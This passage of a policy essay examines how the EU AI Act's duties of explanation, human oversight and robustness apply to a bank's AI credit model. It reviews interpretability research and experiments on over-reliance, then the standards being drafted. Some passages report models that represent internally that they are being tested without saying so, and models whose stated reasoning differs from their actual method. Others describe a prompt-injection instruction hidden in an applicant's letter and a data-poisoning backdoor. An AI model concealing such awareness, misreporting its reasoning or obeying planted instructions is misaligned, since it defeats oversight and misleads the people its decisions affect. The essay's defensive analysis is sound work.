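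In the introductory example, the model completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The graph shows features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which combine with features for "capital" to produce Austin. A more direct path from Dallas to Austin operates in parallel. When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features in the real model, it named other state capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with those for California, it answered "Sacramento". The model therefore did use Texas as an intermediate step.

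Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose their published examples from these successes, and even those show only a small part of what the model did. The method also does not explain the model's attention, the mechanism that moves information between words. This would be a serious gap for a credit file, where the main question may be why the model relied on one page and not another.

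Circuit tracing can also check a model's explanation of how it reached an answer. To add 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku used one path that estimated the sum at about 92 and another that computed its last digit, 5, which together give 95. When asked how it had done this, the model described the method taught in school: adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. It had learned to add and to explain addition separately. Because the school method is also correct, a reader could not have detected the mismatch from the text alone.

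### When simpler tools did as well

In several 2025 comparisons, sparse autoencoders did not consistently outperform simpler methods. Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues found that they had no consistent advantage over simple classifiers on 113 datasets. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues found that a plain instruction changed a model's behaviour more effectively than strengthening a sparse autoencoder feature. They also found that comparing the model's average activity on texts with and without a concept detected the concept better than sparse autoencoders did. Google DeepMind's interpretability team scaled back its work on sparse autoencoders after finding that linear probes detected harmful requests better.

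Examining a model's internal activity may add nothing when the text already contains the answer. Li and colleagues trained probes on this activity to recognise which steps a model's written reasoning contained. The probes worked well, with an area under the curve of 0.84 to 0.98, but a classifier that used only the text did about as well.

In all these tests, the tools had to find something the researchers had already defined and had labelled examples of. A bank can usually define known risks, such as discrimination by sex, and label examples of them too. The case for using features is stronger when nobody knows what to look for.

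### Advances in 2026

Natural language autoencoders describe a language model's internal activity in sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of a model together. The first turns a list of internal values into a description, and the second tries to restore the values from the description alone. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model's internal activity represented that it was being tested, but its output did not mention this. Training rewards only accurate restoration of the values, so a description can be wrong. The researchers checked their findings by other methods.

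The descriptions also revealed traits such as a user's sex or occupation that the model had inferred from context. This could matter in credit and hiring, because an auditor could find out that a model had inferred an applicant's sex from a letter. To learn whether this affected the recommendation, the auditor would still have to change the letter and run the model again.

*What Anthropic’s J-space research means for the future of AI* (Bergmann, 2026) describes an Anthropic paper from July that includes the Jacobian lens, a quicker and cruder way to read a model's activity. The lens translates the activity at one layer into words, using the average effect that small changes there have on what comes later. *Circuits Updates* (Ayonrinde and Lindsey, 2026) reports that an improved version that discards noisy cases reveals intermediate steps more reliably.

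Researchers at the company Goodfire question whether anyone needs to untangle networks before explaining them. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reports that a language model's own units are mostly inactive, that short descriptions can capture what they do, and that their behaviour is predictable. Cammarata goes further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, proposing as a working hypothesis that researchers misread the early evidence for superposition and can now understand most units in models with up to trillions of parameters.

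Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim mainly to fully understand how networks work, but now prioritizes research that can help safety within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that Claude Mythos 5.2 solves much more than its predecessors without writing down its reasoning.

### What the bank could supply

The bank can meet part of Article 86 without any of these techniques. The applicant is entitled to an explanation of the AI system's role in the decision, and the bank knows from its own procedures whether the model made a recommendation and what the loan officer checked. The techniques matter for explaining the main elements of the decision, which Article 86 also requires, and for helping the officer interpret the output under Articles 13 and 14.

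| Question | Who needs the answer | Possible source | Measured reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which facts counted? | Applicant, loan officer | The model's explanation | Corrects 11 to 37% of wrong predictions; 5 to 15% of explanations mislead all predictors |
| Did something improper influence the model? | Loan officer, auditor | Written reasoning | Open models left out 10 to 60% of influential hints |
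| How did the model reach its answer? | Provider's engineers, auditor | Circuit tracing | Satisfying for about a quarter of prompts |
| What did the model infer about the applicant? | Auditor | Natural language autoencoder | No established error rate for decisions about people |
| What would have changed the result? | Applicant | Changing the file and running the model again | Depends on how consistently the model answers |

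Figures like these belong in the instructions for use under Article 13, even though none of them comes from a bank and the tests used far shorter inputs than a credit file. If a provider advertises that its assistant shows its reasoning, a loan officer needs to know how often that reasoning leaves out something important.

A bank's ability to explain a model's output also depends on how much of the model it can access. Li and colleagues distinguish between a model's internal activity, its raw reasoning, a processed summary of that reasoning and the explanation on the user's screen, and each step can remove or distort information. A bank that rents a commercial model may get only the last two. With an open-weight model, its engineers could use the tracing software from Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), but an officer with 20 files a day would hardly have time to study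 a graph for each.

### Understanding the model or documenting its behaviour

The argument for expecting internals research to meet the duty is that it is advancing quickly. Within about two years, researchers went from naming individual features to producing readable descriptions of a model's internal state, and the requirements for credit scoring do not apply until December 2027. If Cammarata is right, the basic obstacle never existed. When a model's stated and actual reasons lead to the same answers, as with 36 + 59, only this research could reveal that the reasons differ.

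But understanding individual units is still far from explaining a decision that depends on thousands of them and on a 2,000-word file. Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, observe that governance proposals often lack the technical tools needed to carry them out. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) uses credit scoring to argue that methods for generating explanations are inadequate and that lawyers should read "explanation" broadly. Under that reading, a bank could justify a refusal by citing its lending rules and the evidence in the file, and could test and document that the model applies those rules consistently. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) suggests that documentation accompanying an explanation method could help providers with Article 13 and deployers with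 Article 86.

I think we have to rely mainly on testing for now, but general test results cannot replace an explanation of the individual case. An applicant who learns that the model is right 95 per cent of the time still does not know why it recommended refusal. To find out, the bank can look for counterfactuals in the applicant's own file, as it would with the credit network. But it has to run each version of the file several times, because a language model may answer differently from run to run. If the model recommends refusal in 14 of 20 runs on the unchanged file, chance was one of the main elements of the decision, and the bank ought to fix that before it writes any explanation.

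The bank can also limit the model to extracting the income, the debts and the missed payments, quoting the line in the file that supports each figure, and let the scorecard make the decision. The officer and the applicant could then check the figures against the documents and see from the points how each one affected the decision. The applicant's letter is harder to include, since the bank wanted a language model in order to judge such letters. The model could sort the stated cause of the missed payment into one of a few categories, such as illness or a bank error, and quote the sentence it relied on. The bank could then give each category a fixed number of points.

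## Whether explanations help people check decisions

Even if a language model only extracts figures from an applicant's file and a scorecard turns them into points, the loan officer has to notice when a figure or score is wrong. Article 14 of the AI Act relies on such overseers. Explanations are supposed to make their job easier, and researchers have tested whether they do.

Many experiments measure the accuracy of people's final decisions, which can improve while oversight gets worse. Suppose the bank's model gives the right yes-or-no recommendation on 80 of 100 files, and an officer follows 80 per cent of both its right and its wrong recommendations. The officer decides 68 files correctly, 64 by following good advice and 4 by rejecting bad advice. If explanations persuade the officer to follow 95 per cent of both, the total rises to 77, with 76 from following good advice and 1 from rejecting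 bad advice, but the officer catches only one of the model's 20 errors instead of four.

*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a benefit from explanations, but the experiment included only cases in which the advice was correct, so it could not test whether explanations help people reject bad advice.

Researchers also measure several other outcomes, and the law needs only some of them:

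| Outcome | Typical measure | Role in the law |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | Ratings of how clear or useful an explanation is | None |
| Trust | Ratings of confidence in the system | Not required; Article 14 warns against over-reliance |
| Ability to predict the model | Guessing its output for a new case | Helps an overseer understand the system's capacities and limits (Article 14) |
| Detection of errors | Rejecting wrong advice while accepting right advice | Central to Article 14 |
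| Success in contesting a decision | Getting a wrong decision changed | A purpose of the explanations owed to applicants (AI Act, Article 86; GDPR, Article 15) |

### Seeing the formula and missing the error

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 online workers estimated apartment prices with the help of a simple model. Some workers saw the model's formula, which added $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot, while others saw only the resulting price. Some versions of the model used two facts about the apartment and others used eight. Everyone otherwise saw the same apartments and model prices, so differences in behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

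People who saw the two-fact formula predicted its output best. In the first experiment, they also reported slightly more confidence in it than people who saw only the output of the eight-fact version, but they did not follow it more closely.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues then showed everyone a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms, which the formula greatly overpriced. People who could see the formula corrected this error less than people who could not. Judging by the reported test statistics, the difference was about a fifth of a standard deviation in the first experiment and about a third of a standard deviation in the fourth. The researchers suspect that the details of the formula distracted people from noticing how odd the apartment was.

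Two changes to the procedure removed this disadvantage. In the third experiment, participants estimated every price before they heard about the model, and those who later saw the formula corrected the model's errors as well as those who did not. In the fourth, a message pointed out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms, and seeing the formula no longer made a significant difference.

The researchers had found the problem apartments by reading the formula and noticing how much weight it gave to bathrooms. Transparency therefore helped the people looking for faults in the model, but not the people using it to judge apartments one by one.

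### Explanations and joint accuracy

Earlier studies had found that people decide better with explained advice, but the model giving the advice was usually far more accurate than they were. In one study, people identified fake hotel reviews 51 per cent of the time on their own and 75 per cent of the time with the model's help. The model alone identified them 87 per cent of the time, so leaving the decisions to it would have produced better results.

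Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, chose tasks on which people and the model were about equally good. Online workers judged whether beer and book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from a law school admission test. About 100 people took part in each version of each task. On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82 per cent of the time and the model 84 per cent. People who saw the model's answer and its confidence reached 89 per cent. Those who also saw highlighted words explaining the answer reached 88 per cent, which is not a significant difference.

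On the beer reviews and logic questions, explanations of the model's answer made people more accurate when the answer was right and less accurate when it was wrong. The book reviews were an exception, perhaps because most people could see the model's mistakes there without help. Explanations written by an expert did not significantly improve accuracy either, but in one version of the beer task, 70 per cent of the people who saw them found the assistance useful, compared with 57 per cent of those who saw only the model's confidence.

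*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. Explanations made no significant difference. When the person alone was better than the AI alone, the combination did better than either, presumably because such people also know better when to ignore the AI's advice.

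The same researchers repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find and read the studies. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covers 420 papers and reports a similar pattern, in which people working with AI did better than people alone, by 0.53, but worse than the better partner alone, by 0.35. This time, explanations were associated with larger gains over people alone. The finding is exploratory, because studies with explanations may differ in other ways. The gains could also be larger because explanations led people to follow a good model more often, as in the example of the 100 files.

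### Doctors and written reasoning

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the best evidence in favour of explanations. The researchers randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 cases either without help or with one of three kinds of output from GPT-4. Those who got step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without help, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who got a diagnosis with little or no explanation.

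However, GPT-4 was right in 80 per cent of cases when it reasoned step by step and in 75 per cent when it did not. When the researchers compared only cases on which all its outputs were equally right or wrong, the step-by-step reasoning had no significant effect. It still showed a benefit in another analysis, which adjusted statistically for correctness. But the radiologists did not become noticeably better at rejecting errors. When both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, they followed the step-by-step version 30.4 per cent of the time and the short version 30.6 per cent.

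Citations can make a wrong answer more persuasive. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, had 46 physicians answer dermatology questions, then answer again after seeing a language model's answer and its sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. When a physician had been right and the model was wrong, the physician kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases if none of the sources seemed to support the model, but in only 8 of 23 if at least one did. These numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign the sources at random, so the questions where a source seemed to support the model may have been harder.

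Visual explanations have not done much better. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reports that AI predictions raised the accuracy of 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans from 82.5 to 87.7 per cent. Adding saliency maps raised it to 88.5 per cent, which was not a significant further gain.

In another American experiment, 457 hospital clinicians diagnosed patients with breathing failure, some of them with advice from a deliberately biased model. The bad advice lowered their accuracy by 11.3 points without explanations and by 9.1 points with them, a difference that could be due to chance. The explanations did show what was wrong with the advice by highlighting irrelevant features such as low bone density, as the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes.

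Written reasons seem to make people more likely to agree with advice, whether or not it is correct. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), they raised the share of people who followed correct advice from 69.9 to 74.6 per cent, but there was no evidence that they helped people tell correct advice from incorrect. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) tested people on reasoning with planted errors and found that their trust depended mostly on whether they agreed with the answer. People who trusted the model more found fewer of the errors.

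### Lenders who see the discrimination

The experiment closest to the bank's situation comes from the European Commission's research centre and is reported in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues. The researchers asked 1,411 banking and personnel professionals in Italy and Germany to choose between pairs of applicants for loans or jobs. A third of the participants had no AI. The others received grades from either a "fair" model or one that used sex and nationality, together with LIME-based marks for each characteristic. The researchers told participants given the second model that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

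The professionals followed both models equally often. Without AI, they had somewhat favoured women, but with the discriminatory model they favoured men. Even when the model's grades were far apart, they chose the applicant with the better grade only about 55 per cent of the time. They also overrode the fair model to suit their own preferences, such as for applicants of their own nationality. Everyone with AI saw explanations, so the experiment cannot isolate their effect, but seeing that a model marked women down was evidently not enough to stop people from following it.

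In interviews, participants said that they put their employer's interests before their own view of fairness, and they asked for guidance on when to override the AI. Money can have a similar influence. *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026) describes a lending experiment in which people were more likely to override the model when explanations revealed that it penalised women or non-white borrowers. But when their bonuses depended on repayment, they asked for the model's predictions and avoided the explanations. Bank officers who are paid by loan performance may therefore not open the explanations.

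### When explanations did help

Explanations work better when they make an answer quicker to check. Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues showed this in 2023 with mazes. A model suggested an exit, and an explanation marked the route to it. In hard mazes, following the marked route took much less effort than solving the maze, and people accepted fewer wrong suggestions with the explanation than without it. In easy mazes, the explanation made no such difference. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a medical review, likewise reports that people defer more to an AI when its output is harder to verify.

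By this standard, a quoted payslip line is a good explanation of an income figure, because the officer can compare the two. If the officer is told only that income added 20 points to the estimated risk, they have nothing to check that claim against.

Listing a system's assumptions can also help people check its decisions. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a small study of people checking the work of AI agents, participants often accepted wrong results because the process looked reasonable. But some found errors by reading a list of the agent's assumptions. For a credit file, such a list might include the model's assumption that a one-off bonus was regular salary.

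The apartment experiments suggest that people should make their own estimate first. In experiments with simulated criminal cases, wrong advice also did more damage when people saw it before making their own judgement. Zana Buçinca and colleagues reported in 2021 that measures such as making people decide first or wait for the advice reduced over-reliance more than ordinary explanations did. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most, so a provider that chooses an interface by user satisfaction may pick one that does less to reduce over-reliance. But deciding first is not enough, because the physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study did so and still gave up correct answers.

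The benefit also depends on the user. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) cites a study in which explanations helped less experienced clinicians most and had no significant benefit for experts.

### Paid volunteers and trained overseers

A trained loan officer might do better than online workers who judge beer reviews for a few dollars, with no training in the task, no career at stake and no customer to face. Some evidence supports this. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro and colleagues found that online workers benefited less from AI than other participants. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with online workers in judging teaching situations. When participants saw highlighted text and written reasoning, wrong suggestions led to wrong decisions 72 per cent of the time among tutors and 84 per cent among online workers. With written reasoning alone,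 the figures were 75 and 80 per cent, not a significant difference.

Studies of judges provide better evidence against general over-reliance. According to *Man and machine* (2026), a review, judges in one experiment followed a risk tool's recommendations 70 per cent of the time, and other studies found frequent overrides. But overriding the tool helps only if the judge is right. In a study of 62 judges, some outperformed the tool, apparently because they made better use of additional information, while others did worse.

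Expertise reduces over-reliance on AI but does not eliminate it. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 80 to 20 per cent among inexperienced readers and from 82 to 46 per cent among very experienced ones. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) gave education experts student work with deliberately wrong scores. When the score was too harsh, the experts' corrected marks were 22 per cent further from the objective rating if the score was labelled as AI-generated instead of human.

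Laboratory conditions may make oversight look easier than it is. The models in Bansal and colleagues' experiments were wrong in 16 to 35 per cent of cases, so participants were regularly reminded by errors to stay alert. If the bank's model is wrong in 2 per cent of cases, an officer with 20 files a day will meet an error about every two and a half days, usually without learning of it. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites an experiment in which recruiters read CVs less carefully when they had a better AI.

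The exact percentages from these experiments are therefore a poor guide to what would happen at a particular bank. Training and experience do matter, and the AI Act requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. But training would have to teach officers to recognise this model's errors, and none of these experiments followed people with such training over months of ordinary work. A provider that relies on its overseers to catch errors has good reason to test whether they do, using real files with known errors mixed in.

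### Applicants who want to contest a decision

There is much less evidence about the people whom decisions affect. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) studies how lay people misread explanations of credit decisions, such as counterfactuals and lists of important factors, and uses a conversational guide to correct their misreadings. To contest a refusal, an applicant has to understand the explanation, but also has to find the error, prove it and persuade the bank.

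The presence of an officer may discourage applicants from trying to check a decision. In *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026) asked 7,651 people to rate the fairness of sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions. Participants rated decisions by an algorithm as less fair than those by a person. Having a person review the algorithm's recommendation removed this gap overall, though only partly among some groups. This was true even when the person hardly checked anything.

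No published experiment appears to measure how often explanations lead to wrong decisions being corrected. Researchers could give people loan refusals, some based on planted errors, explain the refusals to only some of the people, and let everyone appeal. They would then count how many wrong refusals the bank reversed and how many people appealed against correct ones.

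## Turning the legal duties into tests with pass marks

The credit model's provider can test it on another lender's customers, pay people to attack it and count how many planted errors the loan officers catch. This produces a set of percentages, but the AI Act does not specify which percentages are good enough. EU product law has worked this way since 1985. Legislators write "essential requirements" and leave the technical detail to European standards. The European Commission described the procedure when it replied to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions:

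1. The Commission asks European standards organisations, in this case CEN and CENELEC, for standards on particular articles of the law.
2. Their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, drafts the standards. Commission officials may attend and advise but do not take part in the drafting.
3. The Commission checks whether each finished standard covers the legal requirements. If it does, the Commission cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal.
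4. From then on, a provider that follows the standard benefits from a presumption of conformity: authorities take its product to comply with the requirements that the standard covers.

Providers can meet Article 15 without following the standards, but they then have to convince an authority that their own method is good enough. The presumption of conformity does not completely protect providers who follow the standards, because under Article 82 an authority can act against a system that meets every requirement and still endangers people.

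Before release, the provider must also complete a conformity assessment. Under Article 43, providers do this themselves for nearly every use listed in Annex III, including credit scoring, hiring and education, so no outsider has to examine the bank's model before the bank starts using it. A network that reads scans usually needs approval from the outside body that already certifies medical devices. The provider of a biometric system, such as face recognition, may do its own assessment if it has fully applied harmonised standards, but it needs an outside body if no such standards exist.

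Self-assessment makes precise standards more important. If the standard is precise, an authority that investigates the bank's model two years later can repeat the provider's test and compare the result with the pass mark, without first having to argue with the provider about what the test should have been.

### Two missed deadlines and one finished standard

The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, records that the Commission requested the standards in May 2023 and set a deadline of April 2025. CEN and CENELEC missed it. In June 2025 the Commission extended the deadline to August 2025, which they also missed.

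The first standard for the Act, EN 18286, came out in July 2026. It gained legal effect on 14 October, when a Commission decision citing it appeared in the Official Journal, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. The standard covers only the quality management system that Article 17 requires, although CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) says it "changes everything". Its requirements concern matters such as documentation and control over how a company develops and maintains its systems, so a provider could meet them all and still sell a credit model that fails in a recession.

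The table combines the European Parliament's timeline with a list from Luxembourg's Portail Qualité and the pages of individual projects.

| Standard | Subject | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | Published in July 2026, cited in October |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | In development |
| prEN 18229, parts 1 to 3 | Logging, transparency, human oversight | In development |
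| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | Draft released for comment in May 2026, publication planned for January 2027 |
| prEN 18229, part 4 | Accuracy | Project began in August 2026 |
| prEN 18229, part 5 | Robustness | Project began in August 2026 |

Robustness is the furthest behind. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, a project page of the German standards institute, gives 4 August 2026 as the starting date for work on the robustness standard and lists no draft. DIN has the same date for accuracy. The high-risk rules apply to credit scoring from 2 December 2027, which leaves the committee 16 months to write a standard on the least settled part of Article 15. EN 18286 took nearly a year from the start of public comment to publication in the Official Journal. At that pace, a robustness draft would have to be ready for comment around the end of 2026.

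CEN and CENELEC can now skip the final vote on a standard if the comment stage ends with a positive result, according to their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). The committee then deals with the comments in the next version. Skipping the vote saves months, but the first version may contain a fault that a commenter has already pointed out. Providers who follow that version would still get the presumption of conformity if the Commission cites it.

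Article 41 lets the Commission write its own "common specifications" when standards are late or inadequate, and these also create a presumption of conformity. Officials would then have to settle the technical questions that have held up the committee.

### The draft cybersecurity standard

The most advanced standard for Article 15 is the cybersecurity draft, prEN 18282. Under the draft, a provider describes the circumstances in which its system operates, identifies the system's vulnerabilities and the threats to it, decides which risks matter, selects measures, tests them and documents the results. CEN-CENELEC groups the measures under the five kinds of attack or weakness that Article 15(5) names. For each, the provider has to consider how to prevent an attack, detect it, respond to it, resolve it and control its consequences. For the insider who slipped 50 invented borrowers into the loan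 records, the bank might fill in these headings as follows:

| Heading | Possible measure |
|---|---|
| Prevent | Restrict who can add or change loan records |
| Detect | Compare every repayment record with the bank's own accounts |
| Respond | Stop using the model and send applications to loan officers |
| Resolve | Delete the false records and retrain the model |
| Control | Limit the size of loans that the model can approve, so that an undetected backdoor costs less |

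The draft's definitions settle some questions that the Act leaves open. Article 15(5) mentions only technical solutions, but the draft also includes organisational measures, so a call to the applicant's employer could count. The draft also defines prompt injection, which Article 15(5) does not name, and distinguishes instructions that a user types from those hidden in a document, such as the white line in the employer's letter. However, the part on generative AI takes up only about a page, compared with about eleven for the other attacks.

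The draft may define an adversarial example too narrowly, as an input with a "small perturbation". The stickers on the stop sign and the two extra years in the job are not small in the usual sense. They probably fall under "model evasion", which the draft defines more broadly as an attack that alters a system's correct behaviour on particular inputs.

The testing chapter covers poisoning, adversarial inputs, confidentiality attacks, exploitation of the model or algorithm, and red-team exercises, in which people try to break the whole system. It also specifies events in a system's life that trigger testing. A separate clause covers what the attacker is assumed to know in adversarial tests. This clause could supply the threat model that Article 15(5) lacks, if it requires providers to state their assumptions.

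The draft is meant to provide "objective criteria" for deciding whether a measure is adequate. But its clause on acceptance criteria shares a page with two other testing clauses and the start of the next chapter, so it is almost certainly too short to give a pass mark for each attack and each type of system. Providers will probably have to set most of the marks themselves.

Two of the draft's guiding principles loosen it further. Under the first, resilience need only be appropriate and in line with the state of the art, because no provider can eliminate all cybersecurity risks. The second lets a provider replace a technique that is "not reasonably attainable" with an alternative, if the provider can justify this in the technical documentation. Some exception like this is necessary, because a company that builds on someone else's frozen image model can't retrain it against adversarial examples,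 and requiring it to do so would only drive it out of the market. But a bank that assesses its own system also judges its own justification. It could follow the standard in full, claim the presumption of conformity and still rely on a substitute that nobody else has examined.

CEN-CENELEC warns that the text may still change. The Commission could also refuse to cite a standard whose exceptions were too generous.

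### Words that decide the result

*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* asks standard-setters to clarify several terms. It reads "appropriate" robustness as "as resilient as possible", which would make a fixed pass mark difficult. If the mark is 90 per cent and a provider could easily reach 95, a system that scores 90 would pass without being as resilient as possible. A standard could avoid this by setting a minimum and requiring the provider to explain why it did not go further.

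A similar question arises for general-purpose models, for which the Act requires an "adequate" rather than an "appropriate" level of cybersecurity. In English, "adequate" can suggest a lower level, but *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* points out that the French, German, Spanish and Italian versions use the same word for both. All language versions of an EU law are equally authentic, so a provider should not rely on the English distinction.

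Researchers mostly test models, but Article 15 applies to systems. The paper proposes assessing each component separately and then combining the results, but warns that components can depend on each other. Suppose 10 per cent of attacks fool the bank's model, and a filter stops 90 per cent of attacks in its own test. If the two fail independently, 1 per cent of attacks get through both. If every attack that fools the model also fools the filter, 10 per cent do. Separate tests would give the same results in both cases, so a standard for systems needs at least one test of the assembled product.

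The choice of accuracy measure can also decide whether a system passes. Researchers often measure robustness as the loss of accuracy when conditions change. Take 1,000 borrowers, of whom 50 will default:

| | Defaulters the model catches | Good borrowers it wrongly flags | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before interest rates rise | 30 of 50 | 30 of 950 | 95% |
| After interest rates rise | 15 of 50 | 25 of 950 | 94% |

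A provider can call the model robust by reporting only its overall accuracy, which fell by one percentage point, and leaving out the share of defaulters it caught, which fell from 60 to 30 per cent. The paper notes that such selective reporting in fairness tests is called "fairness hacking", and suggests that researchers also study "robustness hacking".

Under the same paper's test, a vulnerability is AI-specific if replacing the model with hand-written rules would remove it. The line of white text in the employer's letter exploits an AI-specific vulnerability, because a program that only copied the salary from a fixed field would not follow instructions. An applicant who claims six years in the job instead of four would deceive a hand-written rule just as easily, so that vulnerability is not AI-specific. The bank must still deal with it, because the general duty in Article 15(5) covers all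 system vulnerabilities.

The Act lists "model flaws" among the AI-specific weaknesses, but the term has no established meaning in machine learning. It could mean ordinary programming errors or anything about a model that an attacker can exploit. The paper favours the second meaning, and so does prEN 18282, which defines a flaw as an exploited weakness in a model's design, architecture, configuration or implementation. On this definition, a tendency to follow instructions found in documents would be a flaw even if all the code worked as intended.

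The draft does not settle what "consistent" performance means, because that question also concerns accuracy and robustness. The two projects that began in August will have to answer it.

### One standard or many

Even with agreed definitions, the right test for one system may be irrelevant to another. Tamponi and colleagues compare two studies of neural networks that detect disease in medical images. One network detects kidney cancer in tissue slides. Its developers feared deliberate manipulation, so they attacked it in six ways, each at three strengths. The other detects signs of tuberculosis in chest X-rays. Its developers expected a change of population to cause problems, so they trained it on images from a hospital in Shenzhen and tested it on American ones. Both teams measured the area under the curve before and after the attacks or the change of population. A standard that prescribed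 only one of these tests would have missed the other team's main concern.

The errors that matter most also differ between applications. A common pass mark for accuracy would suit neither a children's video filter, where letting through one harmful film is worse than blocking several harmless ones, nor a system for detecting shoplifters, where the shop may prefer false alarms to missed thefts.

Tamponi and colleagues therefore propose a layered approach. A general standard would define the terms and the minimum evidence. Standards for particular fields, such as medical imaging, would list the changes a system must withstand and suitable tests for them. The standards organisations would also maintain a public collection of methods and benchmarks, which providers could add to between official revisions.

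The Commission's original request partly supports them, since it asks for a range of technical options where a standard cannot cover each purpose, and for specifications on particular uses where relevant. But *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a 2024 brief by the Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), prefers a small number of general requirements that are still clear enough to apply to specific systems. Tamponi and colleagues call this combination "hardly feasible".

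They are right that robustness needs different tests in different fields, but developing those tests would take a lot of work. A committee that has only just started on one robustness standard will not finish ten by December 2027, and specialists in credit or radiology are scarcer than specialists in standards. The collection of methods looks more achievable. It would not create a presumption of conformity, because only a standard cited in the Official Journal can do that, and someone would have to stop providers from adding tests that their own products happen to pass. But it would quickly show an authority what others in the field consider normal, which is close to what the Act means by the "generally acknowledged state of the art".

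### Two attempts at numbers

Researchers at ETH Zurich, the Bulgarian institute INSAIT and the company LatticeFlow AI published COMPL-AI in October 2024. It translates the Act's principles into technical requirements for language models and assigns them benchmarks scored from 0 to 1. Of the 12 models in the first round, Claude 3 Opus had the highest average, 0.89. Llama 2 13B Chat scored 0.42 on resisting inputs designed to override its instructions. These models are long out of date, but the method is still one of the most complete attempts to turn the Act into measurements.

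COMPL-AI ranks models without setting a pass mark, and an average score would not make a good one. A model that scores 0.9 on nine requirements and 0.2 on the tenth averages 0.83, although it may be useless wherever the tenth requirement matters. Some benchmarks also measure less than the legal duty covers. Under interpretability, for example, COMPL-AI tests whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right. That helps a loan officer decide when to distrust the model, but it does not explain why an applicant was refused a loan. The scores also exclude the effects of the filters, permissions and human checks that surround a model in a product.

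China has gone further and set pass marks. Its national standard for generative AI services, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect in November 2025. It grew out of TC260-003, a technical document that the country's cybersecurity standards committee issued in February 2024 with these minimum requirements:

| What the provider tests | Smallest sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items | 96% acceptable |
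| Training data, checked by software | 10% of the data | 98% acceptable |
| Generated answers | 1,000 questions | 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | No more than 5% refused |

The last two rows belong together because a model that refused everything would pass the first test and fail the second, so a provider cannot pass both by making its model useless. European standard-setters could pair tests in the same way for the bank's fraud filter or for the classifiers around a chatbot.

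Sampling error makes the test results imprecise. A model that refuses 93 per cent of forbidden questions in the long run falls short of the mark but would still pass a random test of 300 questions about one time in ten. The questions also come from a bank that the provider prepares in advance, so the test gives little information about how the model would respond to an attacker who adapts. A test with a clear pass mark can also measure the wrong thing. The Chinese list of unacceptable content includes violations of "core socialist values" along with discrimination and breaches of privacy.

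A pass mark for the bank's assistant would have to specify the attacker as well as the percentage. For instance, it could require that no loan file is changed by any of 300 different hidden instructions, written by people who know the safeguards and have a week to work on them. If the 300 are a random sample of what such people would write and all of them fail, the bank can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about 1 per cent of these people's attacks would succeed. To show with the same confidence that the success rate is below 1 in 1,000, the bank would need about 3,000 instructions, all of which fail.

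### A code of practice for general-purpose models

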